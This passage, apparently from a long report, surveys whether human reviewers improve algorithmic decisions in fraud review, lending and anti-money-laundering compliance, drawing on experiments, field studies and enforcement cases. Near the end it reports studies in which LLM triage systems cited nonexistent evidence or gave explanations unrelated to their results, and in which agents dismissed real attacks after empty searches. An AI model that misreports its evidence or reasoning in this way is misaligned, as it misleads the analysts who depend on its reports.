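Firms often hope that reviewers will catch more mistakes if the software explains its recommendations. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues tested this in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), with three professional fraud analysts and real transactions from an online retailer. The retailer's model automatically approved most transactions and declined the riskiest. The analysts reviewed those in between, about 15% of which were fraudulent, and could approve, decline or escalate each one.

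The analysts judged 500 transactions under each condition. They began with the transaction data alone, then also saw the model's risk score, and later received explanations of the score. An explanation listed the six factors that had most raised or lowered the score. As a control, some explanations instead listed random factors, or irrelevant ones such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

| What analysts saw | Seconds per decision | Accuracy | Frauds caught |
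|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 79 | 77% | 49% |
| Data and score | 51 | 82% | 49% |
| With real explanations (three methods) | 58 to 67 | 81% to 83% | 38% to 41% |
| With random explanations | 56 | 83% | 39% |
| With irrelevant explanations | 62 | 81% | 30% |

With the score, analysts worked faster and were more accurate because they wrongly blocked fewer honest customers, but they caught no more fraud. Real explanations slowed them down again without improving their decisions. Analysts caught a smaller share of frauds with real explanations, but the difference was not statistically significant, so it doesn't show that explanations made detection worse. Approving every transaction would have been about 85% accurate, better than any row in the table, but would have caught no fraud.

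Explanations did raise confidence. Analysts said they were sure of 12% of their decisions with the data alone, 24% with the score, and 27% to 36% with real explanations. A bank that asked its analysts whether explanations were useful could easily be told that they were and conclude that review had improved.

The result also reversed an earlier one. *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021) tested explanations with the same analysts and appeared to show that the explanations improved accuracy. But half of the transactions in that experiment were fraudulent, and the analysis treated every mistake as equally costly. The later experiment was more realistic, though it still had only three analysts. Its conditions also came in a fixed order, so practice may account for part of the gain in speed.

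Explanations written by language models have not clearly worked better. In *From Text to Trust*, people predicted incomes or reoffending with a model's help, and some also received a language model's analysis of the recommendation. The analyses had no significant effect on accuracy or over-reliance, whether people saw them all at once or one after another.

The law students' assistant also gave explanations, but it tied them to passages in the file, which probably matters. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reviews earlier research in which explanations could increase over-reliance, but reduced it when checking the answer was easier than working it out. If "income" lowered an applicant's score, a link to the payslip lets the reviewer check the figure, which a list of factors alone does not.

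### Judging first, giving reasons and being watched

Researchers have also tried to make people think before they accept a recommendation, most simply by asking for their own judgment first. According to *Trusting the Tool*, earlier research found that this reduces over-reliance. It doesn't eliminate the problem, since the pathology experts still abandoned 38 correct answers after writing down their own estimates. Judging first at least leaves a record of those harmful switches.

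Judging first takes reviewers longer because they have to work without the machine's help. The fraud analysts needed 79 seconds per decision from the data alone and 51 with the score, so a firm that asked them to judge first would give up much of the time saved. Milder prompts take less time, but it is hard to say which work best. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several designs on people who reviewed plans and drafts from a language model. Most of the differences between designs in how often people missed errors were not statistically significant.

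Many review systems require extra work only from people who disagree with the machine. Beck and colleagues tested the effect of this by requiring half of their participants to enter the correct value whenever they rejected the machine's. These participants let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct values. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher before adjusting for other factors (68% against 66%) and no different afterward.

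None of these experiments tested whether firms should require reasons for agreeing too, so that accepting an answer takes as much effort as rejecting it. The results make the idea seem plausible, but reviewers might paste the same sentence into every file.

Holding people accountable can also make their decisions worse if they are accountable for the wrong thing. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), online workers sorted images and could revise their answers after seeing an AI's suggestion. They relied on the AI less when an evaluator could see how much they relied on it, and their accuracy fell. The drop in reliance was equivalent to overruling 14% of the suggestions they would otherwise have accepted. They were protecting their image rather than looking for errors. In the emissions experiment, offering a 75-pence bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect. The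 bonus was tiny, and it would not have helped anyone who didn't understand the rules.

### Workload and seeded errors

Under time pressure, the pathology experts still switched from right to wrong answers about 7% of the time, but their estimates were further from the truth. Counting wrong decisions would therefore have missed the loss of accuracy. The sample was too small for anything beyond descriptive statistics, so this is only weak evidence of what happens when a firm shortens its reviews.

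Seeded errors, known mistakes placed among real cases, are useful for measuring how well reviewers catch mistakes, as the emissions experiment shows. Beck and colleagues came close to testing whether they also make reviewers more alert, by making the first three values either all correct or all wrong. People who began with three errors caught no more of the later errors than people who began with three correct values. By contrast, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites research in which early experience with a system strongly affected people's later behaviour.

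The two findings may be compatible. Nobody told participants in the emissions experiment which early values were wrong, so anyone who missed those errors had no reason to become more suspicious. A seeded error might work better as training if the reviewer hears about it soon afterwards, but that experiment did not test feedback.

### From an afternoon to a year

The law students worked for four hours, and the emissions task took minutes. A compliance analyst clears cases all year, and the analyst's habits and skills may both change in that time. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance, mostly in medicine, and found that only 51 dealt with how behaviour changes with repeated use.

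They split the overall effect of a tool into two parts:

overall effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

The immediate effect is the change when someone first gets help. The habituation effect is the difference between someone who has had help all along and someone who is just starting to get it. Suppose an analyst catches 40% of wrong decisions when working alone, 50% on the first day with new software, and 35% after a year with it. The immediate effect is a gain of 10 percentage points, which is all that an experiment lasting one afternoon would measure. The habituation effect is a loss of 15 points, so after a year detection is 5 points worse than it was without the software.

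Wang and Baiocchi also define a skilling effect, which appears when the software is taken away. If the same analyst catches only 30% during an outage, a year of assistance has reduced unaided skill by 10 points. These figures are invented. Habituation could also improve performance if people learn where the software tends to fail, but analysts can learn that only if they find out which decisions were wrong.

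Errors are also much more common in experiments than they are likely to be at work. In the emissions task, four of the seven scored values were wrong, so participants had good reason to keep looking. An analyst who sees one wrong decision in 50 may stop expecting errors, as in the research on rare targets described earlier. But professionals have more at stake than online workers and know their subject better, so short experiments could also underestimate how well they perform.

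Finding out requires a longer test at work. Wang and Baiocchi propose giving some people the tool for the whole test, withholding it from others, and having the rest start or stop using it on different, randomly chosen dates. Deliberately planted errors could provide cases with known answers. A bank could run this test with its own compliance team, but it would have to plan ahead, because it will have no comparison group once every analyst has used the software for a year.

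## When loan staff override a credit model

A lender finds out over months or years whether its borrowers repay, while most experiments last no more than an afternoon. If a lender's staff sometimes override a credit model, its records can show whether the loans turned out better or worse, at least for applicants who got a loan. In studies of such records, staff tended to improve on the model when they had information about a borrower that it lacked, and to do worse when they had other reasons to lend, such as a commission.

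### A slider for credit staff

*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) describes an experiment with 428 lenders, all of them companies that offered trade credit, which lets business customers pay later for goods. All of them used Credit2B, a service whose model predicts whether a customer will pay on time and recommends a credit limit. The average lender had more than 7,000 customers, so its staff could hardly study each one closely.

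In November 2018 the researchers gave about half of the lenders, chosen at random, a slider on each customer's page. It started at the recommended limit, and staff could move it up or down to reflect what they knew about the customer. The other lenders saw only the recommendation. None of the lenders knew about the experiment. Many could already depart from the model to some extent, and the credit outstanding differed from the recommended limit by 62% on average. The experiment therefore measured the effect of giving staff more discretion, not the difference between human decisions and the model's.

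Lenders who had the slider departed further from the recommendations but didn't lend more in total. They made many small cuts and a few large increases. Over the next two months, they had a 13% larger reduction in payment defaults than the control group, and the chance of a debt going to a collection agency also fell more. A "default" here meant that a bill became up to 30 days late, which is much less serious than a borrower no longer repaying a bank.

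Almost all of the improvement came from private companies with no social media accounts. For public companies, and for private ones with accounts, the extra discretion made no detectable difference to late payment. Staff probably had information about the obscure companies that was unavailable to the model. One comment in Credit2B's database records a customer's promise that "we will eventually pay you guys".

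Where several lenders were competing for a customer, those with the slider had more trouble with late payment. Their sales orders also rose by 68% more than the control group's, so they may have knowingly accepted more risk to win business. The model predicted only late payment, so it could not weigh that risk against extra sales. But the order figures relied partly on customers' own projections, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the extra orders came from customers who had received more credit. The published version, *Machine plus man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2020), describes the overall effects as more pronounced in competitive markets, which makes the result for competition harder to interpret than the one for obscure companies.

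The system also didn't save the slider's position, so the researchers had to infer how lenders used it from the credit outstanding. They could compare whole portfolios but could not check whether a particular override was right. Two months is also a short time to judge credit decisions. Still, the random assignment makes this good evidence that some staff had useful information that was missing from their model.

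### Underwriters and software on the same car loans

From the end of 2012, a US car lender randomly assigned half of its loan applications to its underwriters and half to a program that did the underwriters' whole job. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025), in *Rise of the Machines*, found that the program's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate.

*Human vs. Machine* (2020), an early draft by Jansen and colleagues with preliminary figures, covers about 140,000 loans to borrowers with poor credit, at an average interest rate of about 19%. Of the loans that people underwrote, 23.5% defaulted. A rate 6.8% lower would be about 21.9%, or 16 fewer defaults per 1,000 loans.

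The underwriters and the program performed about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. On riskier and more complex ones, the underwriters' results got much worse while the program's stayed fairly stable. This counts against a common argument for keeping underwriters, that they handle difficult borrowers better. In the draft, the program's profit advantage was 20.8% for borrowers with below-average credit scores, above-average debts relative to income and a past bankruptcy.

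Incentives may have been a bigger problem for the underwriters than poor judgment. They earned a monthly commission, and the lender had to outbid several others for each loan. They charged 0.44 percentage points less interest than the program, which made their bids more likely to win but the loans less profitable.

For high-risk borrowers, the lender also restricted loans above 125% of the car's value. The underwriters' loans clustered right at 125%, and those loans were 40.2% more likely to default within three years than the program's. The underwriters kept to the limit but still made the risky loans it was meant to discourage. Paying staff differently might fix some of this.

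The underwriters in this study also worked without the program's recommendation, so the results do not show what they would have done with it. An older study, *The Impact of Information Technology on Consumer Lending* (Einav, Jenkins and Levin, 2009), has the same limitation. It followed a large car finance company as it adopted automated credit scoring, and estimated that profit rose by roughly $1,000 a loan. About half the benefit came from screening out risky borrowers and half from offering more generous loans to safer ones. Both studies suggest that a good model beats unaided staff at this kind of lending, but a lender that already has the model needs to know whether its staff improve the results when they override it.

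### The outcomes a lender never sees

A lender can't see whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the "label", the outcome that would show whether a decision was right, exists only for applicants who got a loan.

When a loan officer approves an applicant the model rejected, the lender eventually learns whether that was a mistake by seeing whether the borrower repays. It usually can't learn this when the officer rejects an applicant the model approved, because it makes no loan. It also learns nothing about applicants rejected by both, so it can't tell whether the officer approved the best of those the model rejected.

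Suppose a repaid loan earns $1,000 and a default costs $9,000, so lending is profitable if fewer than one borrower in ten defaults. In a year, officers override the model 100 times. In 50 of these cases, they approve applicants the model refused, of whom 46 repay and 4 default. The repaid loans earn $46,000 and the defaults cost $36,000, a net gain of $10,000.

The officers also refuse 50 applicants the model approved. The value of those refusals depends on how many of the 50 would have defaulted:

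| Would have defaulted | Gain or loss from the 50 refusals | Gain or loss from all 100 overrides |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 50 | −$30,000 | −$20,000 |
| 4 of 50 | −$10,000 | $0 |
| 10 of 50 | +$50,000 | +$60,000 |

The lender's records are identical in all three cases. A manager who looked only at the loans would conclude that the officers had made $10,000, when they might have lost $20,000 or made $60,000.

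The missing outcomes can also make officers too cautious. The fear of blame described earlier may discourage them from approving applicants the model rejects, but it does little to stop them from refusing good customers, because the lender never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

The lender could get the missing information by approving a few of the refused applicants at random. If one in five would default, each of these loans would lose $1,000 on average, so ten would cost about $10,000. Ten loans would also be too few to show much, because at that rate there is an 11% chance that none of them would default.

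The two field experiments handle missing outcomes differently. A supplier that cuts a customer's credit limit can usually still see whether the customer pays, so fewer outcomes are missing in trade credit than in ordinary lending. Costello and colleagues got similar results when they assumed that the supplier had refused credit to customers who disappeared from the data. In the car-loan experiment, random assignment made the two sets of applications comparable, but the researchers saw only the loans the lender bought. The program and the underwriters produced similar numbers of loans, so the program probably didn't do better just by refusing more people, but profit per loan does not show how many good borrowers either of them turned away.

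Selective labels can also mislead the next version of a model. Suppose officers approve low-income applicants only after seeing savings that the software doesn't record. These borrowers repay, so a new model trained on their loans rates low-income applicants as low risk and approves even those who have no savings.

### When a mortgage lender says no

In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025) used confidential records of US mortgage applications to look for racial discrimination in lenders' decisions. The records showed both the underwriting software's recommendation and the lender's final decision. The software was race-blind, but minority applicants were less likely to get its approval because they tended to have lower credit scores and to borrow more relative to what they had.

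After the researchers accounted for the risks they could observe, lenders were 1 to 2 percentage points more likely to refuse minority applicants than comparable white applicants. Part of this gap has an innocent explanation. If race-blind software treats two groups differently even when their recorded risks match, it must be using relevant facts missing from the researchers' data, and lenders may be responding to the same facts.

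If that is right, removing lenders' discretion from approvals would close at most a small part of the average gap, because most of that gap reflects differences in risk factors. Individual lenders or officers could still discriminate a great deal without this being visible in the average. The study also can't show whether the refused applicants would have repaid, so it measures unequal treatment better than it measures mistakes.

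An officer who refuses an applicant the software approved may also be following the lender's policy rather than personal judgment. In a 2021 version of the study, Bhutta and colleagues noted that lenders often set tougher standards than the software does. Testing whether officers' own judgment adds anything would require separating refusals required by the lender's policy from those officers chose to make.

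Earlier research found more bias in lenders' decisions. *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, describes a study in which in-person lenders rejected minority applicants about 6% more often than comparable applicants. Algorithmic lenders showed no such difference. The researchers estimated that discrimination by loan officers led to between 0.74 million and 1.3 million rejections from 2009 to 2015, but found that it declined over those years. That decline and the risk factors that Bhutta and colleagues detected may each explain some of the disagreement. As the summary's title suggests, minority borrowers still paid more when no loan officer was involved.

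### Loans with no employee involved

Lenders already make many consumer loans without a loan officer. Upstart fully automated 91% of its loans in the first half of 2026, as described earlier. PYMNTS's *Upstart Says Originations Leap as Consumer Credit Strength Improves* gave the same figure for the third quarter of 2025, so the share seems to have levelled off.

Upstart defines full automation as "no human intervention by Upstart", so one of the banks that use its models may still have checked a loan counted as fully automated. The figure is also a share of loans, not applications, so it doesn't show how many people the software turned away without an employee looking at their case. The other 9% of loans did not necessarily involve an officer's judgment of the borrower, since an employee might only have checked a payslip.

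The partner banks' role is likely to shrink. As of August 2026 they were the lenders of record, but Upstart planned to make its own national bank the main originator (Pape, 2026, *Who loses when Upstart becomes its own lender?*). Upstart, which builds the model, would then also be the lender, and there might be no second institution with its own reasons to question a loan.

Upstart's results also show that a model's forecasts can be too optimistic for months at a time. In a filing, Upstart said that as of 30 June 2026 it expected personal loans from five quarters in 2023 and 2024, excluding small-dollar loans, to miss the returns it had targeted when the loans were made. This is weak evidence for bringing back loan officers, because the loans may still have made money and officers would have had to predict the same economy. An officer who saw a few files a day would also have struggled to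 notice that a whole quarter's loans were slightly too risky.

### The Earnest settlement

In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million in a settlement with the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office. The office's announcement, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), emphasised Earnest's AI models, but the settlement itself, *Assurance of Discontinuance*, also makes serious allegations about the company's human underwriting. Earnest denied the allegations, and because the case was settled, no court tested them.

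According to the attorney general, underwriters at Earnest could in practice override the model on approvals and prices until 2018, although written policy required a senior credit officer or committee to approve exceptions. Earnest had no written policy on how to make these exceptions and no practice for recording them. An underwriter could give a discount to someone with a job at a top law firm even when the applicant's model score corresponded to a higher rate. Some applicants with similar finances got different results, and staff discussed individual underwriters' biases in internal messages.

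Until September 2017, the model's score for refinancing student loans took into account how often former students of the applicant's college defaulted. The attorney general alleged that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones, in both approvals and loan terms. Underwriters could override the score throughout that period. If the allegations are right, their discretion didn't correct this disparity and also led to inconsistent decisions.

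Earnest allegedly designed a later model, for new student loans, at least partly to copy its past refinancing decisions. A lender might do this because a new product has no repayment history. Past decisions exist even for applicants who never got a loan, so copying them avoids the problem of selective labels. But the model then learns whom the staff approved instead of who would repay, so a lender can remove its underwriters from the process and still keep their biases.

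Until June 2023, a fixed rule rejected applicants without at least a green card before they had submitted a full application, so they never reached an underwriter or a credit assessment.

When a model produced no specific reason for a refusal, Earnest also sent the case to an employee, who had to work out the reason without knowing how the model had reached its decision. Employees who refused applicants themselves had to choose reasons from a menu, and if the true reason was missing, they picked another. Human involvement therefore made some of the legally required explanations less accurate.

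Under the settlement, Earnest must document every decision in which a person judges an applicant's creditworthiness and keep the record for at least four years. For each application, it must also record the model's prediction, how it used the prediction and what it decided. If the applicant took a loan, the record must include any missed payments or default. These records contain most of what a lender needs to compare its staff's overrides with its model, an analysis that the April 2026 federal guidance no longer discusses in detail. The settlement requires Earnest to check overrides for discrimination, but not for whether they improved its lending. Earnest will also have no repayment data for the applicants it refused.

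### Unusual applicants and faulty models

The studies conflict less than they seem to about whether lenders should keep staff who can override a model. The car-loan program did well with complex borrowers, but they were complex mostly because of facts in the data: low scores, large debts and past bankruptcies. Software can weigh many such facts at once. An applicant can also be unusual because an important fact is missing from the data. That was probably true of the obscure companies in the trade-credit experiment, where people helped.

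According to *The value of Man in AI and Man*, a presentation about a small-business lender in the Chinese province of Zhejiang, people made the lender's decisions from 2016 to 2020 and AI made them from 2021 to mid-2023. The lender then brought back loan officers to make decisions with access to the AI's recommendations. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, found that these officers added more profit beyond the AI's recommendations when decisions drew on more "soft" information, which is hard to put into a database, and less when their own interests conflicted with the lender's. These findings fit both field experiments, although the lender's decision to bring officers back doesn't prove that they were worth their cost.

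How a firm asks its staff to use their discretion may also matter. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when they were encouraged to evaluate an AI's recommendations critically. At Earnest, underwriters could disagree with the model but had no written rules for when to do so. A lender could reasonably ask officers to name the fact the model is missing before they override it. That would still let the trade-credit staff act on what they knew about a customer, but would make it harder to give a discount on a hunch.

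It is much less clear whether staff protect a lender from a faulty model. None of these experiments introduced a fault to see whether anyone noticed. The car-loan data also end in July 2019, so they do not show how the program would have performed in the pandemic, when past income suddenly became a much weaker predictor of repayment. An underwriter who heard that a local employer had closed could have acted on it that day, while a model might have needed months of missed payments to adjust. Some lenders may keep underwriters partly for this reason. Khoei's *When Models Fail* finds that the degree of automation varies considerably between car lenders and between parts of the same lender's business.

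## Automated compliance checks and the people who clear their alerts

A bank that checks for money laundering gets much less feedback than a lender does. The lender eventually finds out which borrowers repay, but a launderer whose payment goes through has no reason to tell the bank. The bank's analysts may also spend most of their time on customers who have done nothing wrong.

### From a check to a report

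The checks begin when someone applies for an account. The bank verifies the person's identity and assigns a risk rating. It should also find out what the account is for. The bank looks more closely at higher-risk customers, such as politicians and their close associates. Sanctions screening compares the names of customers and of the parties to payments with official lists of people and organisations the bank may not serve. Once the account is in use, transaction monitoring uses fixed rules, a statistical score or both to look for suspicious behaviour.

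An alert from any of these checks goes to a first reviewer, who either closes it, for example because a customer only shares a name with someone on a sanctions list, or passes it to an investigator. US banks send any resulting report to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime bureau. According to FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024), banks must generally report transactions of at least $5,000 that they suspect, or have reason to suspect, involve illegal funds or have no lawful purpose. If a sanctions match is real, the bank must refuse the business.

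The later checks depend on information collected in the earlier ones. A series of $9,000 cash deposits is normal for the owner of a busy restaurant but strange for a student, and monitoring software can't distinguish the two cases if the bank never asked what the customer does for a living.

Sanctions screening is also difficult because the same name can appear in many forms. Most systems use "fuzzy" matching, which scores how similar two pieces of text are. One common method counts the single-letter insertions, deletions and changes needed to turn one into the other. Two Federal Reserve researchers, Allen and Hatfield (2025), give an example in *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?* using Havin Bank Limited, a name on the US sanctions list. Shortening it to "Havin Bank Ltd" takes four deletions, while changing just one letter gives "Haven Bank Limited", which could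 be a different company. A threshold loose enough to catch the abbreviation will therefore also flag "Haven Bank Limited".

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a bank processes 1,000,000 payments, of which 1,000 are suspicious. Its software catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. That makes 800 true alerts and 9,990 false ones:

share of alerts that are right = 800 ÷ (800 + 9,990) ≈ 7.4%

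The software is right about 99% of innocent payments, but there are 999 of them for every suspicious one. Catching more of the suspicious payments would hardly change the result, whereas flagging fewer innocent ones would change it a great deal:

| Suspicious payments caught | Innocent payments flagged | Alerts | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 10,790 | 7.4% |
| 100% | 1% | 10,990 | 9.1% |
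| 80% | 0.1% | 1,799 | 44.5% |

At 8 minutes each, the first review of 10,790 alerts would take one person more than 200 working days.

Measured false-alert rates are scarcer than estimates. *Hybrid Quantum Algorithms for Trade Surveillance Analytics* (2026) repeats an industry estimate that more than 95% of alerts are false. It also reports a test of a model that caught 60% of suspicious accounts and flagged 15% of innocent ones. Half of the model's alerts were right, but 20% of the accounts in the synthetic test data were suspicious. If the same model checked the million payments above, only about one alert in 250 would be right. According to the paper, alerts would be less reliable in real use, so a bank comparing products should ask how common crime was in the test data.

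Some real systems do much better than the estimate suggests. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that analysts at OCBC, a bank in Singapore, confirmed 61% of the alerts from an older set of rules. Those rules covered only "money mules", customers who pass on the proceeds of fraud, which is probably easier than detecting every kind of crime.

Such rates also depend on the analysts' verdicts. If analysts wrongly close half of the true alerts, the bank will record more false alerts than there were, and the software will look less accurate than it is.

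### Payments that TD Bank never monitored

Enforcement records show what happened at three banks whose checks fell short. These were failures of scope and staffing, and not of advanced AI.

In October 2024 TD Bank, then the tenth-largest bank in the United States, agreed to pay $3.1 billion to four US authorities, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Anti-money laundering*. FinCEN imposed $1.3 billion of this and the OCC (2024) imposed $450 million. TD admitted the facts in its plea agreements with the Justice Department but neither admitted nor denied FinCEN's other findings.

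Between January 2018 and April 2024, TD's software did not monitor 92% of the bank's transactions, or 74% by value, according to the International Compliance Association's *The high price of negligence*. ASIS International's *TD Bank Pled Guilty* puts the unmonitored total at about $18.3 trillion. The unmonitored transactions included nearly all domestic transfers through the network that carries wages and bill payments. Compliance employees had proposed a rule for these transfers in 2012, but a senior manager rejected it.

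Even payments that the software covered could be almost impossible to flag. TD applied rules designed for wire transfers to Zelle, a service for sending money between individuals. One rule raised an alert only when an account received at least $10,000 within five business days, but Zelle had a limit of $10,000 over 30 days. An AML rule aimed at terrorist financing through Zelle took effect in February 2023, nearly six years after the service launched at TD.

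The bank was also short of staff. In 2018 it had a backlog of more than 70,000 alerts. When a senior executive raised concerns the following year, the head of anti-money-laundering responded partly by looking for ways to "scale back review or investigative rigor". From 2017 to 2019 the compliance budget stayed roughly flat while the bank grew.

FinCEN found that managers considered updating the list of high-risk countries in the monitoring rules but approved only changes that would not increase the number of false alerts. For rules on cash machine withdrawals, adding all the high-risk countries would have raised monthly alerts by more than 250%. A bank can keep its alert queue short by monitoring less, and its records will then show fewer overdue alerts.

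Even when an alert led to action, the action could come too late. From 2018 to 2021, customers whose accounts TD was waiting to close received more than $5 billion. Until about the summer of 2019, one person reviewed all requests to close retail accounts.

### Starling's shortened sanctions list

The FCA fined Starling, a British app-based bank, £28,959,426 on 27 September 2024. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), a configuration error meant that from July 2017 to January 2023 Starling screened individual customers only against people on the UK sanctions list who had British citizenship or residency. That was 39 of the 3,088 people and organisations on the list. At least one sanctioned person opened an account.

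In the last seven months before Starling found the fault, the system produced no sanctions alerts for individual customers. Nobody noticed, because Starling had no reports on the number of alerts and no formal method of testing the system. An absence of alerts could mean either that no customers were on the sanctions list or that the system was missing them. Entering a few names from the list as test customers would probably have exposed the error in an afternoon.

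After correcting the settings, Starling rescreened 3.5 million customers and got about 48,000 alerts. Even if every name on the UK list had belonged to a Starling customer and caused one true alert, about 94% of the alerts would have been false. A separate review of 3,988,143 past payments produced 795,712 alerts, about one for every five payments. At 8 minutes per alert, a first review would take about 106,000 hours. Starling Bank (2024) accepted the findings.

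### Monzo's growth and its undecided alerts

Monzo, another British app-based bank, grew from 590,000 customers in February 2018 to 5.8 million in February 2022. The FCA fined it £21,091,300 on 7 July 2025. This was the FCA's tenth fine in four years against a bank for weak financial crime controls.

According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2025), Monzo gave new personal customers a default rating of "No Identified Risk" and did not ask for their occupation or what they planned to use the account for. In early 2019 it stopped requiring an address check, and some people gave Buckingham Palace as their address. Monzo had concluded that the check didn't reliably predict crime, but 47% of the customers it considered higher-risk had failed it, compared with about 20% of current account customers overall.

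Monzo relied on transaction monitoring, and so on the people who cleared its alerts, to make up for what it didn't know about customers. An outside review in late 2019 found inexperienced or poorly trained staff and no written guidance on how to investigate an alert. The software didn't show which payment had triggered an alert, so staff had to work that out. Monzo let them close an alert as "undecided" if something looked unusual but they couldn't explain a clear suspicion. In the first half of 2019, 45% of alerts were undecided, although staff escalated some of these.

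The FCA required Monzo to appoint an independent expert, who re-examined 30 cases that staff had not escalated and disagreed with the outcome in 14. In eight of them, staff had not considered the case adequately and could have escalated it as a true alert. In seven of the 20 cases that began with an automated alert, the reviewer had not addressed the payments that triggered it.

Eight out of 30 is 27%. Even if the cases were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 12% to 46%, and the cases may not have been typical. Still, this is rare direct evidence of how often reviewers clear alerts they should have pursued.

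### Why a wrongly closed alert stays hidden

If a first reviewer escalates an innocent customer, an investigator rereads the file and will probably notice the mistake, but a true alert that the reviewer closes is usually not reviewed again. The customer has no reason to object, and the EU's coming rule on human intervention does not mention closed alerts.

A quality check can also miss these mistakes because of the numbers involved. Suppose reviewers handle the 10,790 alerts in the earlier example and make 160 mistakes in each direction. They escalate 800 alerts, of which 160 are innocent, and close 9,990, of which 160 are truly suspicious. A manager then rechecks 30 files from each pile and recognises every mistake:

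| | Escalated alerts | Closed alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Share that are wrong | 20% | 1.6% |
| Chance that 30 files contain at least one mistake | 99.9% | 38% |

The reviewers wrongly cleared as many alerts as they needlessly escalated, but the manager will most likely find only the needless escalations. Reviewers who get feedback mainly on those may learn to escalate less.

Banks often depend on outsiders to find what they missed. TD processed more than $300 million for a property investment fraud between 2018 and 2023. It began filing reports only after law enforcement inquired in 2021, and those first reports covered about 1% of the suspicious activity. It reported nearly all the rest in 2024.

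When analysts wrongly close alerts, the software can also be trained to repeat their mistakes. OCBC's system uses analysts' verdicts to retrain its model and labels cleared customers as innocent. If an analyst wrongly clears a mule, the next model is trained to treat similar customers as harmless. Lenders have a similar problem with refused applicants, although the outcomes for those applicants are missing from the data rather than wrong.

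### Language models in screening and triage

Language models could help with the first review because they can read customer notes, news reports and payment descriptions together. Researchers have tested them on several parts of the process. In April, US regulators withdrew the 2021 statement on money-laundering models, so banks adopting language models there no longer have it to refer to.

For sanctions screening, Allen and Hatfield compared language models with fuzzy matching on 2,756 pairs of names or addresses. The pairs were identical, unrelated, or close variants, only some of which referred to the same thing. On average, the larger language models produced 92% fewer false matches than the best fuzzy method and found 11% more true ones. Language models can match "Ltd" to "Limited" by meaning, which isn't possible by counting letters.

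The test favoured the language models in some ways. Half of the pairs were true matches, whereas almost none are in a real system. The names all belonged to organisations, from ten countries in Europe, North America and Oceania, so the result is little evidence of how well the models match transliterated personal names. The models were also more than 10,000 times slower than fuzzy matching. Using fuzzy matching for the clear cases and a language model only for the doubtful ones cut the running time by 45% with no loss of accuracy, and newer models may be faster. This division of work seems sensible, as long as a person still tests whether the fuzzy matching drops true matches.

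Deciding which alerts to pursue is harder. Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026), in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, compared several systems on synthetic alerts:

| System | Suspicious alerts escalated | Escalations that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 78% | 18% |
| Model of links between accounts | 71% | 46% |
| Language model alone | 60% | 31% |
| Language model with retrieved evidence | 73% | 49% |
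| The same, with "what-if" checks | 75% | 53% |

For every 1,000 suspicious alerts, the fixed rules would send about 4,300 alerts to investigators and the best language-model system about 1,400. The language-model system would fail to escalate 250 of the suspicious alerts, compared with 220 under the fixed rules. Many banks would accept 30 more missed alerts in exchange for so many fewer to investigate, but these figures come from invented data, and missed alerts tend to stay hidden.

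The language model working alone was given only a summary of the alert and a selection of transactions, and 38% of the evidence it cited didn't exist. Giving it policy documents and customer records, and rejecting answers with invalid citations, nearly eliminated citations to nonexistent evidence. But even in the best system, 12% of the sentences in the explanations were not supported by the evidence they cited. An analyst who checks only that the cited evidence exists will miss these unsupported claims.

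The "what-if" check removes a key piece of evidence, such as a payment, and runs the model again. If that evidence was the reason for escalating, the recommendation or its explanation should change. The best system responded properly 76% of the time. In the other cases, an analyst could have read a convincing reason that had little to do with the result.

### Agents that investigate and draft reports

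An AI agent can take over more of the investigation because it chooses what to look up. In *AMLBench* (2026), a test based on real blockchain incidents, an agent traces funds through a series of searches, using the results of each to choose the next. The agent also decides when it has enough evidence, since the investigation ends when it submits a valid result. Its final report may not show which leads it ignored.

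*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) studied agents that sorted 1,247 cybersecurity alerts, and found that they tended to dismiss real attacks when their searches returned no records. A redesigned agent retrieved at least some records before deciding on any attack alert, and it escalated 23 of 26 attacks that all the earlier approaches had missed. A compliance agent could make the same mistake by treating an empty news search as evidence of innocence when it may have searched for the wrong spelling of a name.

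Some systems make it easier for an analyst to notice this. The customer-checking agent in *AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems* (2025) has instructions to cite its data and point out missing information, and its screen shows which tools it uses. The analyst still has to look at the screen to notice, for example, that the agent never searched the payment records.

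Other agents write the suspicious activity report. *Co-Investigator AI* (Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses separate agents to plan, identify the type of crime, gather outside information and check compliance. The system's developers, who wrote the paper, say it is significantly faster and more accurate than traditional methods.

Published evaluations often omit information a compliance manager would need. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026) describes a card-fraud agent that its developers tested on 500 investigations. They measured how well it recovered evidence and whether its reasoning was consistent, but not whether its confidence matched its accuracy. A money-laundering study described its model's output as similar to an analyst's without comparing it with any analyst's work. Alexander and Xiao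 (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, recommend taking claims about adoption with "a pinch of salt" because banks have no clear definition of adoption.

### A live system at OCBC

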